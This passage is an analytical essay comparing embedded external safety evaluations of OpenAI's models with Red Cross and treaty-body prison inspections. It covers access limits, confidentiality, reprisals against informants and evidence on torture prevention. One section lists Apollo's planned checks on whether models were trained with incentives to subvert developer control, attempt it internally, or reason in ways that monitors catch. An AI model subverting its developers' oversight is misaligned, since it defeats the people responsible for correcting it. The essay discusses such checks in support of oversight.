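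If Apollo finds the cancelled entry, OpenAI can still ask it to redact the document as confidential. Apollo's report might then state the conclusion and add that readers can't see the evidence. If Apollo finds nothing and OpenAI declines to attest, readers might learn only that the company would not confirm what an employee had told Apollo. They couldn't tell whether the team had skipped the test or the engineer had misunderstood.

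A rule like this makes sense, since the engineer could be wrong (another team may have run the test without telling her) and a careful assessor would look for confirmation anyway. But OpenAI is the one that confirms the fact, and it also controls most of the records Apollo could use instead. Apollo also can't request an attestation without revealing that it has heard about the skipped test. If only a few people on the approved list knew about the skipped test, their managers could probably guess who had talked.

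The outcome would differ somewhat for Transluce. If it had found the cancelled entry in a document and OpenAI had redacted it, the directors would still read about it in the unredacted version. If the test concerned an internal-only model, the public report would probably not mention the entry.

### The three dismissed researchers

The engineer would have a recent reason to keep quiet. About six weeks before OpenAI announced the pilots, it fired three members of its safety team. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

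OpenAI first said that the three researchers had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 9 October it added that an internal investigation had confirmed this and found a "significant breach of trust". The researchers said that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). They also accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

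The two accounts are partly compatible, because a researcher's job can include working with outside evaluators and still limit what the researcher may tell them. To decide who was right, an outsider would need to know what information the three passed on and whether anyone had authorised it. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, took the researchers' side in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* and argued that the firings exposed the danger of self-policing.

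Whatever the three researchers did, their colleagues saw people lose their jobs over contact with an outside safety group. Some employees will probably now say less to the assessors, or wait for explicit permission to speak. The new rules could help a little, because an employee on the approved list knows that the company has allowed the conversation. The three researchers and OpenAI disagreed about whether theirs had been allowed. But the rules don't help an employee who has noticed something wrong, isn't on the list and doesn't want a manager to know. Prison inspectors interview detainees in private because detainees, too, may not want the people in charge to know what they report.

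### The gap between the pledge and the pilots

None of the published terms come close to the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable" to that standard, though it will see internal information that outside evaluators have not generally had. Apollo had asked for employee-level access in September and described its November terms as "scoped rules of access". METR's terms at Anthropic are much closer to what Altman promised.

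Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thought this mattered because employees "help you find your blind spots". Assessors can ask for a document only if they suspect it exists. An employee who has worked on a model for a year could tell them which test always gives odd results, or which monitoring system the team has stopped trusting.

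Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and he considered the groups credible. But he concluded that they did not meet Altman's September pledge. He noticed that OpenAI had presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for much less, and had not mentioned the pledge. He feared that the company was backing away from the pledge.

OpenAI explains the limits on access by saying that it gives each group what its evaluation needs, which can include source code, training data and discussions with the engineers responsible. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the groups have "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use. The company also told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

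Limiting access to what each evaluation needs has some merit. In six weeks, a small team may learn more from the right transcripts than from unguided access to everything. Narrower access also reduces the harm from a leak. But OpenAI decides what each evaluation needs. Transluce can request more as it goes, but OpenAI can refuse, even if an assessor discovers halfway through that the important evidence is elsewhere.

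Apollo seems to have run into this limit within weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. According to Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, OpenAI was limiting the work to "one part of one model's training". Even before this complaint, Apollo had described the terms as weaker than its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding.

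The narrowing matters a lot because of what Apollo set out to check. It planned to assess four claims about OpenAI's models:

- training did not give them an incentive to subvert their developers' control
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- the models have not attempted it during use inside the company
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

One counterexample would refute any of the first three claims, and Apollo might find one even in a small part of one training run. But Apollo could not confirm the claims from that part alone, because a problem might lie elsewhere in the training or in another model. If Apollo finds nothing, that would therefore offer little reassurance unless OpenAI widens the access before the four months are over.

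The complaint does show that the right to discuss one's own access has some practical value. Apollo criticised the terms while its staff were still working under them, so the public heard about the problem before a final report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the pilot, had warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked the access they needed.

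## Red Cross detention visits, where access is exchanged for silence

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visits a prison only if its staff can choose which prisoners to interview and see them alone. In return, it reports what it finds to the authorities and almost never to the public. OpenAI, by contrast, decides which of its employees may talk freely to outside assessors. Unlike the ICRC, METR chose to publish, and it accepted heavy redactions so that it could release something about Anthropic.

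### The terms of a visit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a neutral humanitarian organisation founded in Geneva in 1863. In wars between states, it visits prisoners of war and interned civilians under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has ratified (ICRC, 2016). In civil wars and internal unrest, it generally needs the consent of whoever holds the prisoners. According to the ICRC (2022), it comments on how the authorities treat detainees but not on why they are holding them.

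The ICRC will not begin visits until the authorities accept five conditions, which it treats as non-negotiable:

- access to every place of detention and every detainee that the Conventions or the agreement covers
- access to all the premises there, including punishment cells and interrogation rooms
- private interviews with detainees whom the ICRC selects
- return visits as often as necessary
- a complete list of detainees, or permission for the ICRC to register them itself

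A prison director who could choose the interviewees would probably choose healthy ones, and a director who could refuse return visits could more easily punish prisoners who complained. Registration makes it harder for the authorities to make a prisoner disappear, because someone outside the prison has a record of the prisoner's name.

ICRC delegates often visit with a doctor, an engineer or an interpreter. They first meet the managers and collect plans and numbers. They then tour the site with prison staff, interview detainees for as long as they need, and finish by discussing their findings with the managers. They pass on what a detainee told them only if the detainee agrees, and they check it against other evidence.

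After a visit, the ICRC usually gives the authorities a confidential report. The government is not allowed to share any part of it with anyone else, so it can't quote a favourable paragraph and leave out the rest. If a government publishes an incomplete or inaccurate version, the ICRC reserves the right to publish the whole report.

### The argument for silence

In the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* and its other statements of policy, the case for confidentiality depends on three claims:

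- Publicity would close the door, because many authorities won't admit a visitor who might criticise them in public.
- Access protects detainees.
- Private pressure works, because officials will discuss a problem frankly and fix it if nobody is embarrassing them.

The ICRC also argues that its staff, who travel through war zones unarmed, are safer if all sides trust them to be discreet. The case for keeping quiet about abuse in prisons depends on all three claims. If the ICRC could publish without losing access, or if private pressure achieved nothing, publishing would help prisoners more.

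The strongest support for the claim that access protects detainees is the practical help that visits bring. In Iraq in 2003, hundreds of families waited weeks or months to learn where the army was holding a relative, and cards delivered by the ICRC were their most reliable source of news. According to *Israel's top court lifts ban on Red Cross visits to jailed Palestinians* (AlTaher, 2026), Palestinian detainees lost a way to report ill-treatment and contact their families when Israel stopped visits during the Gaza war.

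Whether visits prevent violence is less clear. Delegates in Iraq found that most ill-treatment happened during arrest and early interrogation, before prisoners reached the regular camps. The ICRC noted that it usually stopped in camps where officers strictly supervised the guards, so this supervision may have prevented more violence than the visits did. One prisoner said his interrogators beat him more when he threatened to complain to the ICRC.

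### When the ICRC speaks publicly

The ICRC published its rules for speaking out in *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005), which replaced guidelines from 1981. Its confidentiality depends on the authorities' commitment to take account of its recommendations. If private talks fail, it can quietly ask other governments to use their influence. It can also say publicly that the talks are going badly, without describing the abuses in detail. As a last resort it can publicly condemn specific violations, but only if it meets four conditions:

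- The violations are major and either repeated or likely to recur.
- Delegates saw them, or reliable and verifiable sources have established them.
- Private talks, and any appeals to other governments, have failed to end them.
- Publicity is in the interest of the people affected.

The ICRC rarely voices its concerns publicly. The Irish Times' *Red Cross committee denounces abuses in Myanmar* lists five earlier cases between 1979 and 2004, which concerned Rhodesia, the Iran-Iraq war, Bosnia, Rwanda and the route of Israel's West Bank barrier.

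On 29 June 2007, the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, denounced Myanmar's government for major and repeated violations against civilians and detainees, including forcing detainees to work as porters for the army (ICRC, 2007). He said the ICRC had repeatedly raised the abuses, but the authorities had not stopped them.

By the end of the year, the ICRC had a much smaller operation in Myanmar, but the denunciation can't have ended its prison visits. The government had barred those since January 2006, according to Human Rights Watch, and its restrictions had also led the ICRC to close field offices during 2007.

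Myanmar provides little evidence about whether publicity leads governments to deny access, since the ICRC had already lost access to the prisons there. The ICRC's own conditions make this a general problem. If it condemns a government only after everything else has failed, it will often have little access left to lose, and it stays silent in the cases where publicity might do the most damage. Treaty bodies that may publish some of their findings still get into prisons, so publicity doesn't always end access.

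There is better evidence that discretion makes officials more candid. Military intelligence officers in Iraq told delegates they estimated that 70 to 90 percent of the detainees there had been arrested by mistake. They are unlikely to have said this to a visitor who planned to publish it.

### What the ICRC told the coalition in Iraq

Much of what outsiders know about the ICRC's private pressure comes from a leaked report. *Report of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2004) summarised about 29 visits between March and November 2003 to 14 detention sites run by the US-led coalition in Iraq. It also recorded several earlier warnings and their results. Most of the rest comes from testimony by US generals and an army investigation.

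| When | What the ICRC reported | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2003 | Interrogation methods at Umm Qasr camp | A political adviser to the British commander | Systematic use of hoods and plastic handcuffs stopped immediately |
| May 2003 | Over 200 allegations of ill-treatment during capture and interrogation | US Central Command in Doha | Foreign detainees no longer had to wear wristbands marked "terrorist" |
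| Early July 2003 | About 50 allegations from the military intelligence section at Camp Cropper | Coalition forces | The section closed, and ill-treatment of these detainees fell sharply or stopped |
| October and November 2003 | Nakedness, darkness and threats at Abu Ghraib prison | The officer in charge of interrogation, then a brigade commander | Abuses continued until December |
| February 2004 | A summary of the findings from 2003 | The head of the occupation and the top US general in Iraq | The general in charge of the whole region saw it in May |

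The first and third warnings suggest that private pressure can work quickly, though both results come from the ICRC's own account and may have other causes. At Umm Qasr, brutal treatment reportedly ended when the 800th Military Police Brigade, later at the centre of the Abu Ghraib scandal, took over as guards. At Camp Cropper, the detainees moved to a regular facility but stayed in solitary confinement for nearly 23 hours a day, which the ICRC considered a serious violation of the Conventions.

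At Abu Ghraib in mid-October, ICRC delegates found prisoners naked in empty concrete cells in total darkness, reportedly for days at a time. They broke off the visit and demanded an explanation. The officer in charge of interrogations told them this was "part of the process". Prisoners who cooperated could earn clothes, bedding and a lit cell. The ICRC's doctor found that some prisoners had memory problems, acute anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

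*AR 15-6 Investigation of the 800th Military Police Brigade* (Taguba, 2004), the army's own inquiry, dated the abuses at Abu Ghraib to between October and December, so they continued after the delegates had protested on the spot. Military intelligence staff at Camp Cropper had used some of the same methods, including isolation in dark cells. Closing the section there may have moved the abuse instead of ending it, but the ICRC's account doesn't establish this.

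The confidentiality rule, which was meant to keep Red Cross findings from the public, also helped keep them from senior officers. The written warning about Abu Ghraib went in November to Janis Karpinski, who commanded the 800th Brigade. Ricardo Sanchez, the top US general in Iraq, learned of it only after the February report, according to *All Red Cross Reports Now to Go Through Miller* (Rhem, 2004). Sanchez's superior, John Abizaid, told senators that the July report had never reached his headquarters. "Sometimes commanders at the lowest level get the report and work on it confidentially," he said.

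Karpinski said that senior officers in Baghdad had treated the allegations in "a light-hearted manner". The army replied on 24 December in a letter that she signed but said others had drafted. According to a senior officer, the letter asked the ICRC not to make unannounced inspections of the cellblock where the worst abuses took place.

The February report did reach Washington, so poor paperwork can't explain everything. The US State Department (2004) told a member of Congress that it and the National Security Council had the report on 5 March, and that Secretary of State Colin Powell received a memorandum about the allegations on 11 March. The public did not learn of the report for another two months.

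### What changed after the leak

On 7 May 2004 the Wall Street Journal published long extracts from the report. Kellenberger said he was "profoundly disturbed" that this had happened without the ICRC's consent (ICRC, 2004). Twelve days later, senators questioned Abizaid and Sanchez for several hours. Abizaid admitted that the army had "a real problem" with how it handled ICRC reports. The army made one general, Geoffrey Miller, responsible for receiving the reports and taking them to senior commanders.

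Some of this might have happened without the leak, since photographs of the abuse were already public and Taguba had investigated in February. But the new procedure addressed a failure that had lasted for months, and the army adopted it only when outsiders were asking questions. An extract from the report also prompted the army's criminal investigators to examine allegations by 25 detainees, according to the US Army Criminal Investigation Command's *CID Report of Investigation* (2004).

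The leak did not end the ICRC's access either. Its delegates visited Camp Bucca, another US camp in Iraq, on the day of the Senate hearing. But the coalition knew that the ICRC had not wanted the report published, and might have reacted differently if the ICRC had released the report itself.

Pierre Krähenbühl, the ICRC's director of operations, explained the organisation's earlier silence at a press conference recorded in the ICRC's *Iraq* (2004). He said the authorities had improved some material conditions and the ICRC believed its visits made a difference. If it had not believed this, he said, it might have "taken other measures". He also acknowledged that it faced "a broader pattern and a system", not just individual acts.

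Abu Ghraib seems to meet the first two conditions in the ICRC's later rules, because the abuse was serious and repeated, and delegates had seen some of it themselves. It was harder to judge whether private talks had failed, because they had worked elsewhere in Iraq. A visitor who sees some progress can nearly always justify one more private conversation, even while the worst abuse continues.

The people in charge learn about a problem from a private report but get little new reason to fix it. At Abu Ghraib, the officer who received the Red Cross's complaint considered the treatment a normal part of interrogation. An outside assessor who reports only to an AI company's board, as the White House accord allows, could get the same response.

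### Guantánamo and the secret prisons

The ICRC also reported privately on Guantánamo Bay, the US detention camp in Cuba. Girod (2003), who headed the ICRC's Washington delegation, sent the State Department a confidential paper on 23 December 2003 about the ICRC's fifth visit, which had lasted from 18 August to 10 October. The original went to Miller, who commanded the camp at the time. Five months later, Miller was receiving the ICRC's reports in Iraq.

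In November 2004 the press obtained a later ICRC report that described the treatment of Guantánamo detainees as tantamount to torture. The US government rejected the charge.

The CIA meanwhile held other prisoners in secret and gave the ICRC no access to them. The right to see every detainee is of little use if a government hides some of them. Delegates first met fourteen of the CIA's prisoners in late 2006, after the government had moved them to Guantánamo. The ICRC's confidential report on their treatment became public in 2009, after President Obama had ordered the CIA to close its prisons, so its publication can't explain that decision.

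### Whether silence makes a prison look respectable

Critics object that confidential visits can make a detaining power look better than it is. A government can truthfully announce that the Red Cross visits its prisons, and people who don't know the findings may assume that conditions are decent. The US army did something similar in 2004, when it presented its December letter as evidence that it had dealt promptly with the ICRC's complaints but refused to release the letter, citing the tradition of confidentiality.

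The ICRC answers that confidentiality has limits. It allows itself to say publicly that talks are going badly, partly so that no one mistakes its silence for approval. It also regards public campaigning by other organisations as complementary to its own work. Krähenbühl added that the prisoners it visited valued its approach most.

This is a reasonable defence of what the ICRC does for prisoners, but it does little for the public. The ICRC stays silent about good and bad prisons alike, so its silence about a prison should not count as evidence of the conditions there. Many people won't know that, and a public warning may come only after months of failed talks.

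### The right not to testify

The ICRC's silence extends to the courts. In 1999 judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to let prosecutors call a former ICRC employee as a witness in *Simić*. They held that the ICRC could not do its work without confidentiality, and that states had accepted this when they ratified the Geneva Conventions. They also found that customary international law protected this confidentiality.

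The International Criminal Court later wrote the protection into its Rule 73. Its judges can't compel current or former ICRC staff to disclose what they learned through their work. If the information is of great importance to a case, the court must consult the ICRC, which can still refuse. Prosecutors may use the ICRC's public statements and the same facts if someone else learned them independently. No other organisation received this privilege when states negotiated the rules.

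The ICRC argues that a commander who expected its delegates to testify for the prosecution would probably not let them in. If the delegates do not testify, however, a court may lose the only neutral eyewitnesses to a crime. Their testimony could matter most for prisoners who died and cannot testify themselves.

### Closed doors in Russia and Israel

Despite its discretion, the ICRC has had no access to prisoners of war in Russia since 2024, its spokesperson confirmed in Reuters' *Red Cross says no access to Ukrainian POWs in two years* (2026). UN investigators have gathered evidence of systematic torture there, which Russia denies. The Straits Times' *Red Cross says no access to prisoners of war in Russia* (2026) reports that the ICRC had visited thousands of prisoners on both sides earlier in the war.

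The Geneva Conventions clearly apply to this war, but the ICRC has no means of enforcing them. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, raised the matter with senior Russian officials in Russia on 1 and 2 July 2026 (ICRC, *Russia*, 2026). In October, about 1,500 captives whom Russia had never confirmed as prisoners of war were facing prosecution, according to *Russia has kept the Red Cross away from Ukrainian POWs since 2024* (Stanovych, 2026). One captive soldier's wife said that whenever families located a relative, Russia moved him to another prison, which a register and return visits are supposed to prevent.

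Israel has kept the ICRC from visiting Palestinian detainees since October 2023. In June 2026 its Supreme Court ruled that the blanket ban had no legal basis and went against decades of precedent, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli High Court overturns ban on Red Cross visits to security prisoners*. The ICRC was ready to resume visits by the end of that month. *Give Red Cross access to Palestinian prisoners, Israel's Supreme Court demands* (Swan, 2026) reported that the government was still not complying on 29 September, and that the court had given it until 11 October to explain how it would let the visits resume.

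## Treaty bodies that inspect prisons, and whether their visits reduce torture

The ICRC depends on consent for many of its visits, but many governments have signed treaties that oblige them to admit other prison visitors. These visitors report to the government first, though in Europe most of their reports eventually become public. It is hard to tell whether their visits reduce torture. The main evidence, a study of sixteen countries over thirty years, suggests that visits help, but less than letting a suspect see a lawyer straight away.

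### Three bodies and their powers

The Council of Europe's *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture* (1987) set up the Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT). All 46 member states of the Council, which is separate from the European Union, have joined the convention, and each has one seat on the committee. Each state's parliamentarians propose three candidates for its seat, and the governments of all the member states elect one of them, so no government can appoint its own inspector alone.

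A second treaty, the *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2006), covers the rest of the world. States adopted it in 2002, and it created the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture (SPT). The states that have joined elect its 25 members. Each state must also have at least one visiting body of its own, called a national preventive mechanism, within a year of joining. A domestic body can visit the same prison repeatedly, which the SPT can't. *Australia joins Rwanda as one of only two countries* (Australian Lawyers for Human Rights, 2023) reports that the SPT made just over 80 visits to more than 60 countries in its first fifteen years, so most of those countries had received only one or two visits.

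The two treaties grant similar powers.

| Power or protection | CPT (European convention) | SPT (Optional Protocol) | National mechanisms (Optional Protocol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to any place of detention | Articles 2 and 8 | Articles 4, 12 and 14 | Articles 4 and 20 |
| Private interviews | Article 8 | Article 14 | Article 20 |
| Free choice of places and people | Article 8 | Article 14 | Article 20 |
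| Independence | Article 4 | Article 5 | Article 18 |
| Protection from reprisals | No specific article | Article 15 | Article 21 |

The CPT must notify a government before visiting the country. It can then enter any place of detention at any time, including police stations, psychiatric hospitals and care homes that residents are not free to leave. The government knows the week of the visit, but a prison director may not know that the team has chosen their prison. Under the Optional Protocol, the right of entry also covers privately run places if the authorities know that people are held there and allow it.

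A government can object to a visit only in exceptional cases. Article 9 of the European convention lists five grounds: national defence, public safety, serious disorder, a detainee's medical condition, or an urgent interrogation about a serious crime. Even then, the two sides must immediately look for a way to let the visit go ahead. The Optional Protocol allows only temporary objections, for urgent reasons such as a natural disaster, and a declared state of emergency does not by itself justify one.

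Under the Optional Protocol, visitors may speak privately with detainees and with anyone else who might have relevant information, which would include guards and nurses.

States must guarantee the "functional independence" of the national mechanisms and their staff, and provide the resources they need. Each mechanism therefore depends on the state it inspects for its budget. Both treaties also let a government reject particular experts who would accompany the elected members on a visit, but not the members themselves.

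### A visit to the Netherlands

The CPT's visit to the Netherlands in October 2025 is a fairly ordinary example of the process. It was an ad hoc visit, outside the regular cycle of about one visit to each country every four years. The public gets no warning of such visits, but according to the CPT's *Frequently asked questions*, the government learns the exact date a few days or weeks beforehand.

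From 6 to 17 October, a delegation examined how the Netherlands treats detained foreigners (Prevention of Torture website, 2025). It visited immigration detention centres at Schiphol airport and in Rotterdam, police holding cells at the airport, and Ter Apel prison (CPT, *35th General Report*, 2026). It also consulted the ministers responsible for migration and for legal protection.

During a visit, CPT delegates interview detainees in private, talk to staff, inspect the premises and check the records. If a detainee describes a beating, a doctor on the team may examine the injuries while colleagues check the medical files for a record of the incident or look for witnesses. The CPT leaves allegations it does not find credible out of its reports. It presents even well-supported ones as allegations, because it considers criminal investigation a job for the national authorities.

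Before leaving a prison or detention centre, the team usually tells the managers what it found, without revealing who said what. At the end of the whole visit it gives ministers its first observations and names anything that needs fixing immediately. It sends these observations in writing soon afterwards, so the government does not have to wait for the full report.

The CPT (2026) announced that the full committee had adopted the Dutch report at its meeting of 9 to 13 March 2026 and was due to send it to the government. The Netherlands has not agreed to automatic publication, so the government then had to request that the report be published. It was public by 21 June, when Yagunov (2026) reported its publication in *Council of Europe Anti-Torture Committee publishes report on its 2025 visit*. That was about eight months after the delegation went home.

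Since 2007 the CPT had urged the Netherlands to stop detaining migrants under a law meant for prisons, and this was again one of the main findings. The Dutch government had let the inspectors in and, according to Prevention of Torture, agreed with them, but the bill to change the law had stalled for years and migrants were still detained under the old law.

### Who decides what the public can read

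The CPT keeps each report confidential unless the government concerned chooses to request publication. Members must keep what they learn secret even after they leave the committee. When a report is published, members can explain it to journalists but can't add to it.

In practice, most governments ask for publication. The state-by-state figures in the CPT's report add up to 546 reports sent to governments by the end of 2025, of which 500 (92 percent) were public. Eleven years earlier, the share was 87 percent (317 of 363), according to the CPT's *24th General Report*. Twenty states have authorised publication of all future reports in advance, most recently the United Kingdom and Latvia in early 2026. The CPT regards advance authorisation as a sign of cooperation and encourages other states to give it.

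A government can take more than a year to publish a report from the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT). The CPT visited Belgium in May 2025, but its report came out only on 8 September 2026 (CPT, *Belgium*, 2026). Some governments publish their reply with the report, as Cyprus did after a visit in April 2025, according to the CPT.

Russia accounts for 23 of the 46 unpublished reports, and Türkiye for another seven. Russia published two reports in 2013, and the CPT hoped this was the start of a new policy, but by the end of 2025 only four of Russia's 27 reports were public. Russia's withdrawal from the convention took effect on 1 November 2026, according to the CPT's *Russia officially withdraws from the Council of Europe’s Anti-Torture Convention* (2026). The CPT's president, Alan Mitchell, wrote that no independent outside body could now monitor detention there. The 92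 percent publication rate makes the system look more open than it is, because the reports that governments withhold are probably worse than average.

If a government refuses to cooperate or to act on recommendations, two thirds of the CPT's members can vote to make a public statement. The CPT did this eleven times between 1992 and 2024, according to its list of *Public statements*. Four statements were about Russia, two about Turkey, two about Bulgaria, and one each about Greece, Belgium and Azerbaijan.

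The CPT's *Public statement concerning Azerbaijan* (2024) describes what led the committee to issue it. For more than twenty years the CPT had told the government that police were ill-treating detainees. In 2018 Azerbaijan allowed it to publish six reports at once, and the CPT said publicly that torture by the police and other agencies was systemic. Delegates saw little or no progress on later visits, and in December 2022 they again found that police widely used violence against detainees, sometimes amounting to torture.

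The CPT began the formal procedure in July 2023. Azerbaijan's government agreed to high-level talks at the end of January 2024, then cancelled them without explanation four days beforehand, two days after the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had refused to accept the country's delegation. The CPT offered new talks in April and got no answer. On 4 June it announced a visit for the following week. Three days later the government replied through its ambassador to the Council of Europe that it would allow no access to places of detention, no private interviews and no meetings with ministers, without citing any of the five permitted grounds.

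On 3 July 2024 the CPT issued its statement and attached its report on the 2022 visit, which Azerbaijan had not agreed to publish. The CPT called the refusal an unprecedented breach of the convention. About fifteen months later Azerbaijan let the committee back in for a full visit, which included police detention centres in Baku. In April 2026 Azerbaijan's interior minister met the CPT's president to discuss the findings, according to the CPT's *Council of Europe anti-torture Committee holds high-level talks in Azerbaijan* (2026).

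Like the ICRC in Myanmar, the CPT had already lost access before it spoke out, so the case can't show whether criticism causes monitors to lose access. But the statement did not prevent the CPT from returning, and it may have hastened its return. The delay in publication is more troubling, because for the nineteen months between the December 2022 visit and the release of the delegates' findings, the public knew less about Azerbaijan's police stations than the government did.

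The SPT's rules are similar but somewhat weaker. It too reports confidentially and publishes when the state asks. If a state publishes only part of a report, the SPT, like the ICRC, may publish all of it. To condemn a state that won't cooperate, the SPT must ask a separate UN body, the Committee against Torture, which votes on whether to make a statement or release the report.

### Australia turns the SPT away

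In October 2022 the SPT came to inspect places of detention in Australia, which had joined the Optional Protocol, but it suspended the visit on 23 October. Officials had kept the delegation out of several places, made full inspections difficult at others and withheld some of the documents it asked for, according to Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Suspends Visit To Australia Citing Lack Of Co-operation* (2022). The states of New South Wales and Queensland had refused entry, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Urgent action needed following termination of UN inspection* (2023).

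The SPT asked for assurances that it could return and work without restrictions. It did not get all of them, and on 20 February 2023 it terminated the visit (Scoop, *UN Torture Prevention Body Terminates Visit To Australia*). The SPT's chair, Suzanne Jabbour, said that the federal authorities had cooperated well but that access in the two states was still unresolved (Rappler). The federal government said it deeply regretted the decision. Rwanda is the only other country where the SPT has terminated a visit, according to the Australian NPM's *NPM Joint statement* (2024).

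Two collapsed visits out of more than 80 is a low failure rate, but it leaves out any visit where a government quietly hid one wing of a prison. On paper, the treaty gave the SPT every right it needed, and the federal government had accepted those obligations. Other governments could still keep the delegation out, and the SPT could not overrule them.

The SPT still wrote a report on what it had managed to see, and members of Australia's national mechanism published a response, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. Australians learned that two states had turned inspectors away, which is useful to know, but they did not learn what the inspectors would have found.

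### Reprisals against people who talk to inspectors

In 2012 a prisoner in Ukraine told a CPT delegation that he had been severely beaten after the committee interviewed him on an earlier visit. He said his attackers made him shout to the other inmates that he would never again complain to the CPT. Because such cases were serious and common in Ukraine, the CPT opened the procedure for a public statement in March 2013. It has never made one about Ukraine. It also credited the Ukrainian authorities with showing that determined action from the top could achieve a lot.

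By early 2015 the CPT had described intimidation or reprisals in its published reports on at least ten countries, including Spain, Greece and Hungary. Officials had put prisoners in solitary confinement on invented grounds, moved them to worse conditions, withdrawn support for their early release or had them assaulted. Some had put pressure on prisoners' relatives, or on colleagues they suspected of talking. The CPT's *18th General Report* also mentions staff who warned detainees not to complain and questioned some of them after the delegation left.

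Private interviews reduce this risk but can't remove it, because guards can usually see who went into the room. If the CPT then raises a complaint that only a few people could have made, the managers may guess who made it.

The Optional Protocol forbids officials to punish anyone for giving information, "whether true or false", to the SPT or a national mechanism. Without that phrase, a prison director could decide that a complaint was a lie and punish the prisoner for lying. The rule also protects guards who give information. The European convention has no such rule, so the CPT treats reprisals as a breach of the state's general duty to cooperate.

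Inspectors also take practical precautions. The SPT sends each government its policy on reprisals along with its programme of visits, and before a visit it looks for evidence of past reprisals in that country, according to the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture. The CPT recommends that governments:

- forbid staff to record the names of people the visitors interview
- arrange more frequent independent visits to places where the risk is high
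- move a threatened prisoner, with the prisoner's consent, or transfer the staff responsible
- make reprisals a specific crime, as France did in 2014 for people who talk to its national mechanism

Most of these measures depend on the government, which may be part of the problem. The CPT conceded that monitors may be "fighting a losing battle" where the authorities are not committed to preventing reprisals.

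The CPT has observed that reprisals are most likely where ill-treatment is most common. The prisoners with the most to report therefore also have the strongest reason to keep quiet. If inspectors hear few complaints during a visit, staff may be treating prisoners well, or prisoners may be too afraid to complain.

### What Carver and Handley found

Richard Carver and Lisa Handley tried to measure what prevents torture in their book *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016). The Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT), which promotes visits to places of detention, commissioned the study. It covered 16 countries from 1985 to 2014 and combined statistics with detailed case studies, according to the APT's *Does torture prevention work?*. The countries ranged from Norway and the United Kingdom to Turkey, Ethiopia and the Philippines.

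Carver and Handley first had to find a way to measure torture, which governments hide. They wrote on the blog International Law Observer that existing indices recorded too many changes that had not really happened, so they designed their own scale, the Carver-Handley Torture Score. It takes account of how often torture happened, how much of the country it affected and how severe it was. For each country, they compared annual human rights reports with other documents and with interviews.

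According to OpenGlobalRights' *Torture prevention works but only with right ingredients*, the researchers then listed about 60 preventive measures, drawn from treaties and international recommendations, and sorted them into four groups. They used statistical analysis to compare these measures with the torture scores, and also considered each country's broader political situation.

| Group of measures | Example | Link with less torture |
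|---|---|---|
| Detention safeguards | Police let a suspect call a lawyer and tell the family | Strongest, if police applied them in practice |
| Investigation and prosecution | A court convicts an officer who tortured a suspect | Positive, but weaker |
| Monitoring | Independent visitors arrive unannounced | Positive, but weaker |
| Complaints bodies | An ombudsman receives a prisoner's letter | None that the study could detect |

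Torture declined in all 16 countries. Laws alone achieved little because police often ignored them, and results depended on whether officers followed the safeguards at the station. The CPT also encounters this gap between law and practice. When it reports ill-treatment, some governments respond by quoting the law that forbids it, as if this proved that it could not have happened.

It makes sense that detention safeguards came first, because police are most likely to torture suspects in the first hours or days, when they want a confession, and a lawyer can be there that night. In 2025, a record year, the CPT made 22 visits to 20 countries and saw 69 police establishments, so an officer who beats a suspect in a small town runs very little risk that the CPT will walk in. The APT's *Yes, torture prevention works* also links a lower risk of torture to legal systems that rely less on confessions,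 since these give police less reason to use it.

The APT reported that monitoring had a clear effect on torture and that its absence made torture more common. It stressed unannounced visits, which give staff no time to prepare. But the study did not set out to evaluate the bodies created by the Optional Protocol. Only two of the 16 countries had a working national mechanism at any point in the period, and the SPT existed only in its last few years. The result therefore supports independent visits in general but offers little evidence about the system most states now use.

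Carver and Handley qualified their result for complaints bodies in a post on International Law Observer, writing that an ombudsman may still help individual victims even though its findings do not seem to deter the authorities. They also pointed out that international law's strongest obligations concern prosecution and monitoring, and that it gives weaker protection to detention safeguards, which worked best.

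### Objections to the ranking

The physician Hans Draminsky Petersen admired the research but questioned how Carver and Handley had interpreted it. In *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, he objected that they had not analysed how the measures affect one another. He thought ranking the measures could mislead governments, because some may work fully only in combination. He also pointed out that the score left out ill-treatment short of torture, and warned against merging preventive work of very different quality. The journal published the article with a comment by Carver and Handley and his response to it.

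His point about interaction matters most for monitoring. Suppose inspectors visit a police station and check when each suspect first spoke to a lawyer. The officers expect another visit, so they start calling lawyers promptly, and suspects suffer fewer beatings. A statistical comparison could attribute this improvement to access to lawyers, although the inspectors caused it. Visits may therefore reduce torture more than the ranking suggests, but the study can't show how much more.

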